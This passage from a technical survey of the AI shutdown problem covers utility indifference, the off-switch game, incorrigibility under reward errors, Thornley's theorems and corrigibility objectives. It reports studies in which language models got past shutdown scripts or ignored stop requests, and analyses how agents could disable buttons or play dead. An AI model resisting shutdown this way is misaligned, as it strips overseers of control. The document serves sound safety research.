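| 98% or 99% | Leaves the button alone |
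| 100% | Indifferent between leaving, pressing and disabling |
| 101% or 102% | Presses or disables the button |

Holtman proposes making interference difficult. For example, the agent could keep its original reward only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key, so disabling the button would require stealing the key or breaking the encryption.

Holtman proves that the calculated compensation works in a broad class of environments, but one condition is that the agent never gains by rewriting its own reward. In one simulation, the agent refused a bribe of four free petrol cars to delete the compensation rule but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 points for any rewrite raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars.

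Exact compensation also makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button. Holtman's agent upgraded its petrol line one step before the press, and would not give up a single car to protect the electric line it would need afterwards. It was also indifferent to building a second petrol line that nobody could stop. Reducing the compensation to 90% made it choose a line with a stop function, but also brought back some lobbying.

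### Deferring to a person who knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* changes the robot's goal instead of using extra rewards. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which only the human knows. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human allow it or stop it. If the action is worth $U$ and the human is rational, the human stops it exactly when $U$ is negative. Proposing then earns the average of $\max(U, 0)$, which is at least as much as acting or switching itself off would earn. If the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, proposing is strictly better.

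This works because the human's decision depends on $U$. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts a person's decision with a lightning strike, which would stop good and bad actions alike. A robot that expects such interruptions can never do better by waiting for them.

Suppose the action is worth either $+1$ or $-1$, and the robot believes with probability $p$, at least one half, that it is good. The human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case. Then

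$$\text{acting} = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{deferring} = p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e,$$

and deferring beats acting by $1 - p - e$. The robot defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At $p = 0.6$ it defers until the human errs 40% of the time. At $p = 0.99$ the limit is 1%. The table assumes a human who errs 2% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Advantage of deferring | Human error rate at which deference ends |
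|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.580 | 0.380 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.080 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.970 | −0.010 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.979 | −0.019 | 0.1% |

The advantage of deferring is the guarantee's margin for error, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. A robot that is certain defers only if the human never errs, so any human error breaks the guarantee. Bypassing the human does no harm if the confidence is justified, because a robot that is right 99% of the time has little need of a human who is right 98% of the time. But a robot that is 99% confident and right only 60% of the time also bypasses the human, and it earns 0.2 points on average when deferring to that human would have earned 0.58.

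The margin also depends on the stakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In their setting, deferring beats acting when the expected harm that the human prevents exceeds the expected good that the human blocks. If a bad action loses 50 points instead of 1, a robot that is 99% confident its action is good does better by deferring as long as the human's error rate is below about 34%. At 99.99% confidence, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

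Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this makes it less useful. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's average value peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds, under several models of human error, that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is not fully rational.

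### More rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round and has no penalty for asking the human. If each question subtracts $k$ points from the robot's score, the advantage of deferring falls to $1 - p - e - k$. A robot that is 95% confident then stops asking even a human who never errs once the penalty exceeds 0.05 points, a twentieth of the action's value. The robot may still obey an order to stop, but it acts before anyone can give one.

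Repeating the game can make the robot ignore a shutdown order it has received. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes A, which is harmful, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that A is bad but still thinks B is equally likely to be worth $+1$ or $-1$ per round. If it stays on and proposes B, it has a 50% chance of earning 99 points over the remaining rounds, an expected 49.5 points. Shutting down earns nothing, so it stays on.

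Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this case. A rational human who knows that B is good would then reject A without ordering a shutdown, so a shutdown order would mean that no action is worth taking. However, this works only if the human has considered every action the robot might try. Long plans are also harder to judge than single actions, so $e$ is likely to rise with the length of the plan. Any change to the rules can remove deference, though a further change can often restore it.

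### A sign error in the reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns the human's reward by observing the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's model of that reward is wrong.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The number $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or $-50$. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the robot infers it from the action the human recommends. In 10% of cases, however, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

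For the faulty robot, the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes this action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human gets at most 2 points in any game, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot chooses the risky action but before the loss occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order. A value learner obeys orders only because they are evidence about $\theta$, and under the faulty reward, continuing is worth more than shutting down at either value of $\theta$. The robot can therefore only interpret the order as a human mistake.

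Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders makes the game worth playing again. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route around the place where it would receive the order, it will, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down does not help, because working robots then shut down too and the human gains nothing.

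The last remedy that Carey tests is a simple form of utility indifference. A robot that shuts down receives what it would have expected to earn from that point by continuing. Carey compares two games that differ only in what avoiding the button does to the robot's score:

- If avoiding the button costs a trivial amount, the faulty robot goes to the button and shuts down when ordered. The human can again win on average.
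- If avoiding the button earns a trivial amount, the faulty robot avoids it. No strategy gives the human a positive average.

In the earlier inequality, $d$ is zero in both games and only the sign of $c$ changes. Carey considers the gain as realistic as the cost, because a robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. If the payment makes the robot exactly indifferent between avoiding the button and shutting down, its choice is undefined. The robot could let the human break ties, but it would be tied wherever it could shut down, so the human would have to make all those decisions.

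The sign error and the trivial gain are failures of very different sizes. A robot that put the possible loss at 10 points instead of 50 would still obey the shutdown order, because continuing would look worse than stopping. Only an error of about 50 points changes its decision. The average result also worsens smoothly as sign errors become more common. Without a working button, the game is worth $1.5 - 25.5\rho$ to a human who always gives the best recommendation, where $\rho$ is the chance of a sign error, so its value stays positive until $\rho$ reaches about 6%. But a shutdown button exists for cases where the programmers have made a large mistake, and in those cases the value learner gives no protection.

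Checking the robot's predictions before trusting it may not catch the mistake. Carey describes a robot that obeys the human for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. Suppose the robot treats a better action and a worse one as the same. It predicts every choice correctly, passes the test and then always performs the worse action, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better one.

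Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that overrides the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove this module and "some small incentive" to keep it, even when the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. That incentive would provide a margin for error, though Carey does not say how to create it.

### Any preference is enough

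Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved in 2024 that the problem does not come from a particular payment scheme or model of human error. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the theorem before disputing its significance. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. Preventing makes a press less likely than leaving the button alone, and pressing makes it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

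- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

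The agent predicts what will happen if someone presses the button and what will happen if nobody does. By the last assumption, the value of each future to the agent doesn't depend on the action it takes now, so the three actions differ only in how likely they make each future. If the agent prefers the future without a press, it chooses the action that makes a press least likely. If it prefers the future with a press, it presses the button.

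The theorem applies however weak the preference is, so the agent does not interfere with the button only if it is exactly indifferent between the two futures or does not rank them at all. The theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering, as when $c = 0$ in the payment scheme.

Thornley's other two theorems cover agents that interfere even when they must sacrifice something to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law and engineering can make AI agents stop, describes how qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and it can remove a 50% chance that the shutdown button is pressed immediately. It will give up as many as 5 points to do so at a discount factor of 0.9,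 and as many as 50 at 0.99.

### Does a request change the preference?

Thorstad accepts the theorem for the sake of argument but denies that it implies dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. The theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The order changes the dog's preference, and Thorstad gives two reasons why an artificial agent's preference may change in the same way.

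One reason is that a request is evidence. If people ask an agent to stop, it should think a catastrophe more likely, and it may then prefer to shut down. This is the argument of the off-switch game, and it depends on how reliable the agent thinks people are. Suppose continuing normally scores 10 points, a catastrophe scores −1,000 and shutting down scores 0. The agent prefers shutdown once it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 1%. If that chance was 1 in 100,000 before the request, and people always object to a real catastrophe, one request is enough only if the agent thinks people raise false alarms in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. An agent that expects false alarms in 1 case out of 100 keeps going. A faulty reward like Carey's could also prevent the agent from recognising the catastrophe as bad.

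The other reason is that an agent that cares about human preferences may intrinsically dislike ignoring a request. Such an agent violates Thornley's last assumption, so the theorem does not apply. The dislike stops the agent from interfering with the button only if it outweighs what the agent expects to gain by continuing. Thornley argues that training agents to dislike tampering with their buttons would be hard. Thorstad replies that this difficulty matters only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, which Thornley's theorems do not show.

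Experiments on language models partly support both sides. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got past the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

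Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and separately by explaining the reason for the shutdown. Because wording had such a large effect, much of the resistance seems to have come from conflicting instructions and not from a stable preference for staying on. A model that accepts shutdown under one wording may therefore resist under another. Thorstad notes that the task involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would stop when its actions were dangerous.

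## Shutdown acceptance with room for error

Some designs try to avoid relying on the exact tie that utility indifference requires. One leaves the agent with no preference about when it stops. Others rank obedience above every other goal, or weight safety heavily enough that it exceeds competing goals by a fixed margin.

### A missing preference

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and shutdown determines its length. A delivery robot that satisfies POST can prefer one 100-step run to another in which it delivers fewer parcels, but it has no preference between any 100-step run and any 10-step run.

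Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. An extra cent of pay would sway someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but not someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. Similarly, a POST robot prefers a slightly better 100-step run to the original 100-step run, but still doesn't prefer it to the 10-step run.

The agent must also choose between actions that make different lengths more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. An ordinary agent scores an action $a$ by the first formula below. An agent that ignores those probabilities can use the second, where the weights $w_l$ are the same for every action:

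$$\sum_l \Pr(l \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid l, a], \qquad \sum_l w_l\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid l, a].$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, and people press its shutdown button after 10 steps with probability 50%. Otherwise it runs for 100 steps. Tampering with the button loses the robot 0.2 points but cuts the chance of a press to 1%. An ordinary agent values leaving the button alone at 55 points and tampering at 98.9, so it tampers. A neutral agent that gives the two run lengths equal weight values leaving the button alone at 55 and tampering at 54.8, so it leaves the button alone. It does so even though the designer gives it no points for being shut down. Utility indifference would fail here because it needs 90 points of compensation for the lost steps.

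The 0.2 points are the neutral agent's only margin against tampering. If tampering instead earned 0.2 points in runs of both lengths, because the robot works faster without its safety checks, the neutral agent would tamper. Holtman's factory agent had the same weakness when disabling the button raised production. Imperfect neutrality also reduces this margin. If the robot's score gave weight $\lambda$ to the ordinary formula and the rest to the neutral one, the robot would tamper once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.45%.

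In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train such agents with a reward that falls each time the agent repeats a game length it has already chosen. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues apply this method in small gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that extends the game. They measure the coins collected as a fraction of the most the agent could collect in a game of that length. The best policy chooses every length with equal probability and collects as many coins as possible in each.

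In a simplified version of this training, an agent plays ten games without remembering earlier ones, and each repeat of a game length multiplies the reward by 0.9. With exact rewards, the agent should choose the long game half the time. If the designer overrates the long game by 1%, the best share of long games rises to 50.5%, and at 5% it rises to about 53%. The agent always chooses the long game only when the designer overrates it by a factor of about 2.6. Training therefore tolerates reward errors far better than an exact payment does.

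An even split doesn't prove that the preference is missing, since an agent with a weak preference and very random choices would also split evenly. A tester could add coins to the long game and check whether the agent chooses it more often. A neutral agent presses the extension button in about half its games, so neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave its button alone when it loses nothing by pressing.

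### Will the gap last?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. They treat the system as a committee whose members must all agree to a change.

Suppose one member of such a committee favours long runs and the other favours short ones. In one situation, if the system disabled the shutdown button, the long-run member would gain 10 points and the short-run member would lose 1. In another, if the system pressed the button, the short-run member would gain 10 and the long-run member would lose 1. Without an agreement, each member vetoes the change it dislikes. If they agree in advance to accept both changes, each gains 9 points overall. The system then disables the button in the first situation and presses it in the other, as an agent with ordinary preferences might.

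*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences don't have to choose strategies that leave them worse off. The standard worry is that an agent might trade a long run with a bonus for a short run, then trade the short run for the same long run without the bonus. The agent can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it previously passed up. It can follow this rule and still have no preference between long and short runs.

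The reply shows that an agent can keep the gap without accepting a sure loss. It doesn't show that training will preserve the gap, and common training methods work against it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) raise a concern about data from people who must always pick one of two answers. If these people find the answers incomparable, their choices may reverse from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to the robot, which weakens the robot's reason to defer. A reward model fitted to these choices also gives each answer a single number, so it can represent a preference or a tie but not incomparability.

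### Strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a lexicographic order, in which the agent compares options first by whether they obey an instruction to shut down and considers the task only when options tie. No amount of task reward can then compensate for evading shutdown. If obeying were instead worth a finite number of points, say 100, a task worth 101 could outweigh it. The value of shutting down also has to depend on the instruction, since a person who says "carry on" doesn't want the agent to stop.

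This works when obedience is a yes-or-no matter that the agent can check exactly. In practice, an agent usually has to estimate how likely each plan is to keep it obedient. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.999998 for a plan to deliver parcels and 0.999999 for a plan to stand beside the supervisor. An agent with strictly ordered objectives will stand beside the supervisor, whatever the deliveries are worth. If the true probabilities are equal, an error of one in a million has overridden the entire task. Such an error could also override a safety objective further down the order, for example by making a plan that includes a lie look slightly more obedient.

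If every estimate of the top objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the chosen plan is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best on that objective. The guarantees for the lower objectives can fail under any error in those estimates, however small, because the error can decide which plan wins before the agent considers the lower objectives.

A designer can repair this by letting the agent use its remaining objectives to choose among all plans within $\tau$ of the best obedience estimate. If $\tau$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the plan that is truly most obedient always qualifies. The chosen plan is then at most $\tau + 2\varepsilon$ less obedient than that plan. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.002$, the chance of disobedience rises by at most 0.4 percentage points. The agent will use this allowance whenever the task rewards it, so the designer has to expect the added risk in practice.

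Current language models don't reliably follow strict priorities even when developers intend them to. Developers put their most important instructions in a system prompt, which should override the user's message. But Schlatter and colleagues, cited by Benavoli and colleagues, found that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

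### Finite weights

Nayebi calls the objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with finite weights. In a single round, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or shut itself off. It also sends the human a message. The sum has five parts, shown here with one possible set of weights:

| Objective | How the agent scores | Weight |
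|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off | 0.5 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the estimated chance that the off switch works | 0.4 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 0.3 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in other quantities, such as whether the power supply works | 0.1 |
| Task | Between $-B$ and $B$, with $B = 1$ here | 0.01 |

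Nayebi's proof replaces each failure with a safe alternative and bounds the gain from below. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting gains $2\alpha_1$, where $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are the weights in order. In the worst case, the change costs $2\alpha_3$ in truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ in caution and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task. The same reasoning for lies and for actions with side effects gives the three margins:

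$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \quad \Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \quad \Delta_3 = -c_{\min}\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5.$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the caution score of an action with side effects. Nayebi's conditions on the gaps between the weights amount to requiring all three margins to be positive. With $c_{\min} = -0.5$, the margins are 0.28, 0.48 and 0.03. The constant $C$ in Nayebi's bound, $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, is then about 39. The bound covers the agent acting without approval, shutting itself off, lying and causing side effects.

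If the planner error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ and the model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ are both 0.001, the bound is about 20%. Lowering it to 1% requires both errors to be about 0.00005. If the planner comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ of the best plan under the learned objective, the margin argument reduces the factor of 4 to 2 and the 20% bound to about 12%.

The guarantee is continuous and avoids strict priority's problem with tiny errors, because a difference of one in a million in deference no longer overrides everything else. But the weights have to keep the caution margin wide while also keeping task differences large enough to survive model error. The caution margin accounts for 33 of the 39 in $C$, and the designer can widen it by reducing the task weight. At a task weight of 0.001, $C$ falls to about 26, but the best and worst task outcomes then differ by only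 0.002 in the weighted sum, and a model error of 0.001 can hide that difference completely. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't help, because errors in the objectives grow by the same factor.

The caution margin has another problem. Nayebi describes $c_{\min}$ as the smallest negative value that the caution score can take. The proof works only if this value is the mildest penalty for any side effect. With the weights above, an action with a caution score of −0.1 loses 0.01 in the weighted sum and can gain up to 0.02 on the task. The agent can therefore increase its weighted sum by causing side effects that score between 0 and −0.2. The score depends on the agent's changing beliefs about the world, so some actions may have very small penalties.

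The theorem also assumes a uniform error bound, so a small average error in each objective isn't enough. Nayebi suggests that developers could measure truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy and caution with distances between a model's internal states, but neither method comes with a bound on its largest error.

Over many rounds, the margins require a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1/9 if the rewards are unclipped. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 at best, but overlooks that raising the caution weight also forces up the larger weights. For higher discount factors, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards, but this can't work when $\gamma \geq 1/2$. If every round's reward lies between $-b$ and $b$, correcting a failure gains at most $2b$, while the loss in later rounds could reach $2b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2b$ when $\gamma \geq 1/2$.

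### A safe agent in a slightly different environment

Even with a good margin in testing, the agent will work in an environment that differs from the test environment. Gunter and colleagues ask how much of its shutdown behaviour carries over. They measure the difference with a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. In the version they use for the "playing dead" example, it is

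$$d(s,s') = \max_a\left[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(s',a)\big)\right].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, using $d$ to measure how far probability has to move. This defines $d$ in terms of itself, but exactly one function satisfies the definition when comparing states from two environments. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to the nearest state in the other.

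A sleep mode illustrates what this distance measures. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while working and nothing while asleep or truly shut down. At each step, a sleeping agent has some chance of waking, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Chance of waking per step | Distance between sleep and shutdown | Chance of waking within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0098 | 9.5% |
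| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

The distance runs from 0 to 1, so the last two sleep modes are almost the same as shutdown. The "playing dead" environment replaces shutdown with such a mode. An agent that wakes once in 10,000 steps would also pass most tests that last 1,000 steps.

Gunter and colleagues' stability theorem excludes this by requiring the safe states to be isolated. It applies to any environment that, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, is less than $\eta$ from the original and has every unsafe state more than $\sqrt{\eta}$ from every safe one. In such an environment, the bound on the expected time to shutdown rises by only one step. At $\eta = 0.0001$, the required separation is 0.01, a hundred times the permitted change. The second sleep mode in the table falls just short of that separation.

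A designer could enforce isolation by making sure that nothing can restart a stopped agent, which means checking for schedulers, backups and copies elsewhere. The theorem assumes rather than ensures that every near-optimal policy shuts down, so under the original reward, stopping must already be better than continuing by some margin.

Gunter and colleagues don't need the agent to be near-optimal if its policy is fixed, as in a trained language model. They represent each state by the model's internal encoding of its input and require the policy to respond smoothly to that encoding. A small change then can't greatly reduce the probability of eventual shutdown, because it can't eliminate every path by which the agent used to reach shutdown.

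The bound on the fall in shutdown acceptance is hard to use at scale. It depends on a measure of how much the environment changes, which multiplies the total movement of all the encodings by half the number of states and by a bound on the policy's sensitivity. With a million states, a sensitivity bound of 1 and a movement of 0.001 per state, the measured change is 500 million. It would have to be far below 1 for the bound to be informative.

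Gunter and colleagues list other limits. An agent can count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while and does harm before it stops. Computing the distance can also take many operations, more than $10^{17}$ by the worst-case formula for two environments with 1,000 states and 10 actions each. A more capable model may also tell test inputs from real ones more easily. This moves the encodings of the two further apart and weakens the guarantee, though developers can measure that change directly.

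### Does approximate corrigibility correct itself?

The stability theorem guarantees at most that a safe agent stays safe after a small change. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the stronger claim that an agent that is only approximately corrigible knows its overseers would like its flaws fixed, so it helps fix them and builds successors more corrigible than itself. He compares developing these systems to "walking along the bottom of a ravine" rather than along a balance beam. Max Harms makes a similar argument for agents whose only goal is to empower the person in charge without manipulating them.

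If the argument is right, approximation error shrinks over time, so the designer would only have to get close enough to full corrigibility at the start. For example, if each redesign halved the agent's departure from full corrigibility, a departure of 10% would fall below 0.01% after ten redesigns.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that this process will fix the flaws developers can see and then stall. The post compares it to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there, but a storm at sea ten years later will stress parts that the lake tests didn't. An AI system would face similarly untested conditions after it has run large research projects, learned from them and redesigned itself. Machine learning makes this worse because training against examples of a bad behaviour can remove the behaviour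 without removing its cause.

The dispute is partly about how fast flaws appear and get fixed. Suppose each upgrade adds two hidden flaws, and developers, with the agent's help, find and fix half of all flaws between upgrades. The number of flaws after each upgrade settles at 4. If they fix only 5%, it settles at 40. The basin argument holds only if upgrades stop adding flaws or the agent finds nearly all of them.

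Commenters on the post disputed how much the agent can help. One asked why an agent couldn't report a developing problem before it affected the agent's willingness to report. The author accepted that such cases exist but expected most changes of this kind to happen quickly once the agent thinks about them. The commenter replied that people often lose a religious faith in stages over a long period, and the author agreed that this was a decent analogy.

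Another commenter argued that an agent that is uncertain about human values will keep learning from corrections, because strong enough evidence can always change its mind. The author answered that such an agent stops being corrigible after enough updates. The off-switch game supports this answer, because the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident.

Neither side has measurements of these rates. The author considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail", based on imagining designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later. The author acknowledges that this exercise could overestimate the risk by rewarding the invention of implausible flaws. The basin argument includes no threshold for how close is close enough. "Playing dead" shows that similar behaviour in tests can't be the measure of closeness, since an agent that plays dead gives developers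 nothing to fix.

### How much compliance varies in practice

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how language models respond to a shutdown request mid-task. They inserted the request into recordings of agents at work and let the model stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's digital signature. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total.

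Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of 300 tests per model and benchmark without the signature check or the instructions that identified a trusted operator. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

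| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

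How often the models failed to comply also depended on the wording of the request. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of tests overall but in 18.2% when the request was a plain instruction to stop. Kimi's rate was 1.8% overall and 7.4% when the request cited a production emergency. Across all models, the rate was 2.7% for the plain instruction and 0.3% for a message that the task had been cancelled. Without the signature check, agents failed to comply in 20.6% of SWE-bench tests and 31.1% of Terminal-Bench tests when they were warned that their token budget was nearly used up and then ordered to stop. When the order came from a human overseer, the rates were 0.9% and 3.1%.

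The timing of the request had opposite effects on different models. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

Biyani and colleagues also hid the overseer's order in files and query results that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agent should have ignored the order in these cases. When there was no signature check, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 tests (81%), Grok in 47%, GPT-5.6-Sol in 38%, and Kimi and DeepSeek in 16% each. Fable 5 stopped in 3%, and Qwen never did.

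## Irreversible mistakes when the environment model is slightly wrong

A shutdown order helps only if it comes before the damage. A warehouse robot that drives off a loading dock wrecks itself in one step, and no later correction can undo that. Whether an agent avoids such mistakes can depend on transitions with near-zero probabilities, which its model is likely to get slightly wrong. Under such an error, some guarantees weaken gradually and others fail abruptly, depending partly on how much weight the agent gives the distant future.

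### A small chance of falling

Suppose a robot works beside the dock and earns 1 point per step, and its model contains no way to fall. In reality it falls with probability $e$ at each step and then earns 0 forever. This is Lobel and Parr's two-state example with the model and the true environment swapped, so the robot's true value while it is working is

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100. The true value is about 99 if $e$ is 0.0001 and about 50 if $e$ is 0.01. It approaches 100 smoothly as $e$ goes to 0, so the guarantee is continuous.

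The long-run average reward is the limit of the mean reward per step as the number of steps grows. Under the model, this average is 1. But for every positive $e$, the robot eventually falls with probability 1, after $1/e$ steps on average, and receives zero reward from then on. The true long-run average is therefore 0, even if $e$ is one in a trillion.

Dividing $V$ by its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives the share of the predicted value that the robot really gets:

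$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma e/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The share of the predicted return that the robot gets depends almost entirely on the ratio of $e$ to $1-\gamma$. When the two are equal, the robot gets about half.

| Chance of falling per step | Share of value at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Share at $\gamma = 0.9999$ | Share at $\gamma = 0.999999$ | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
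| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |

At any fixed discount factor, a small enough model error $e$ does almost no harm, but if $e$ stays fixed, the agent loses almost all of its value as the discount factor approaches 1. A designer who lengthens the agent's planning horizon therefore has to reduce $e$ by the same factor.

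Neither criterion keeps the robot off the dock as a designer would want. Suppose a second job earns 0.9 points per step and carries no risk. At a discount factor of 0.99, the dock job has the higher value whenever $e$ is below about 0.0011. At $e = 0.0001$, a robot with a perfect model takes the dock job and has a 63% chance of falling within 10,000 steps. The robot's value is continuous in the error, but we can infer little from that about whether it will fall.

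A robot that maximises the long-run average refuses the dock job if $e$ is positive in its model, however small, and accepts it if $e$ is exactly 0, so a tiny error in the model can reverse its choice. If the second job also carries a one-in-a-trillion risk, both jobs have an average of 0 and the criterion ranks them equally.

Real agents probably always face some risk of irreversible mistakes. The post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that no agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, because cosmic rays could in principle flip exactly the memory bits that would convince it to do harm. One commenter replied that an agent with more data would plausibly need more false evidence to change its mind. If so, the risk per step falls over time and the lifetime risk can stay small, whereas any constant risk per step would make harm certain eventually. For example,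 if the risk at step $t$ is one in a million divided by $t^2$, the lifetime risk is less than two in a million, even over an infinite run.

### Zero and almost zero

A trap is unreachable only if every transition leading to it has probability exactly zero, and no finite amount of data can show that. Suppose the robot has worked beside the dock for 10,000 steps without falling. A model built from observed frequencies sets $e$, the chance of falling at each step, to 0 and predicts a long-run average reward of 1. A common alternative adds one imaginary observation of each outcome so that none has probability zero. This model sets $e$ to 1 in 10,002 and predicts a long-run average reward of 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two models predict values of 100 and 99. The data show only that $e$ is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

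The continuity proof for long-run average reward in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* assumes that the set of possible transitions stays the same. An engineer can sometimes justify this assumption from knowledge of the machine, for example because a steel barrier is wider than the gap, but not from records alone.

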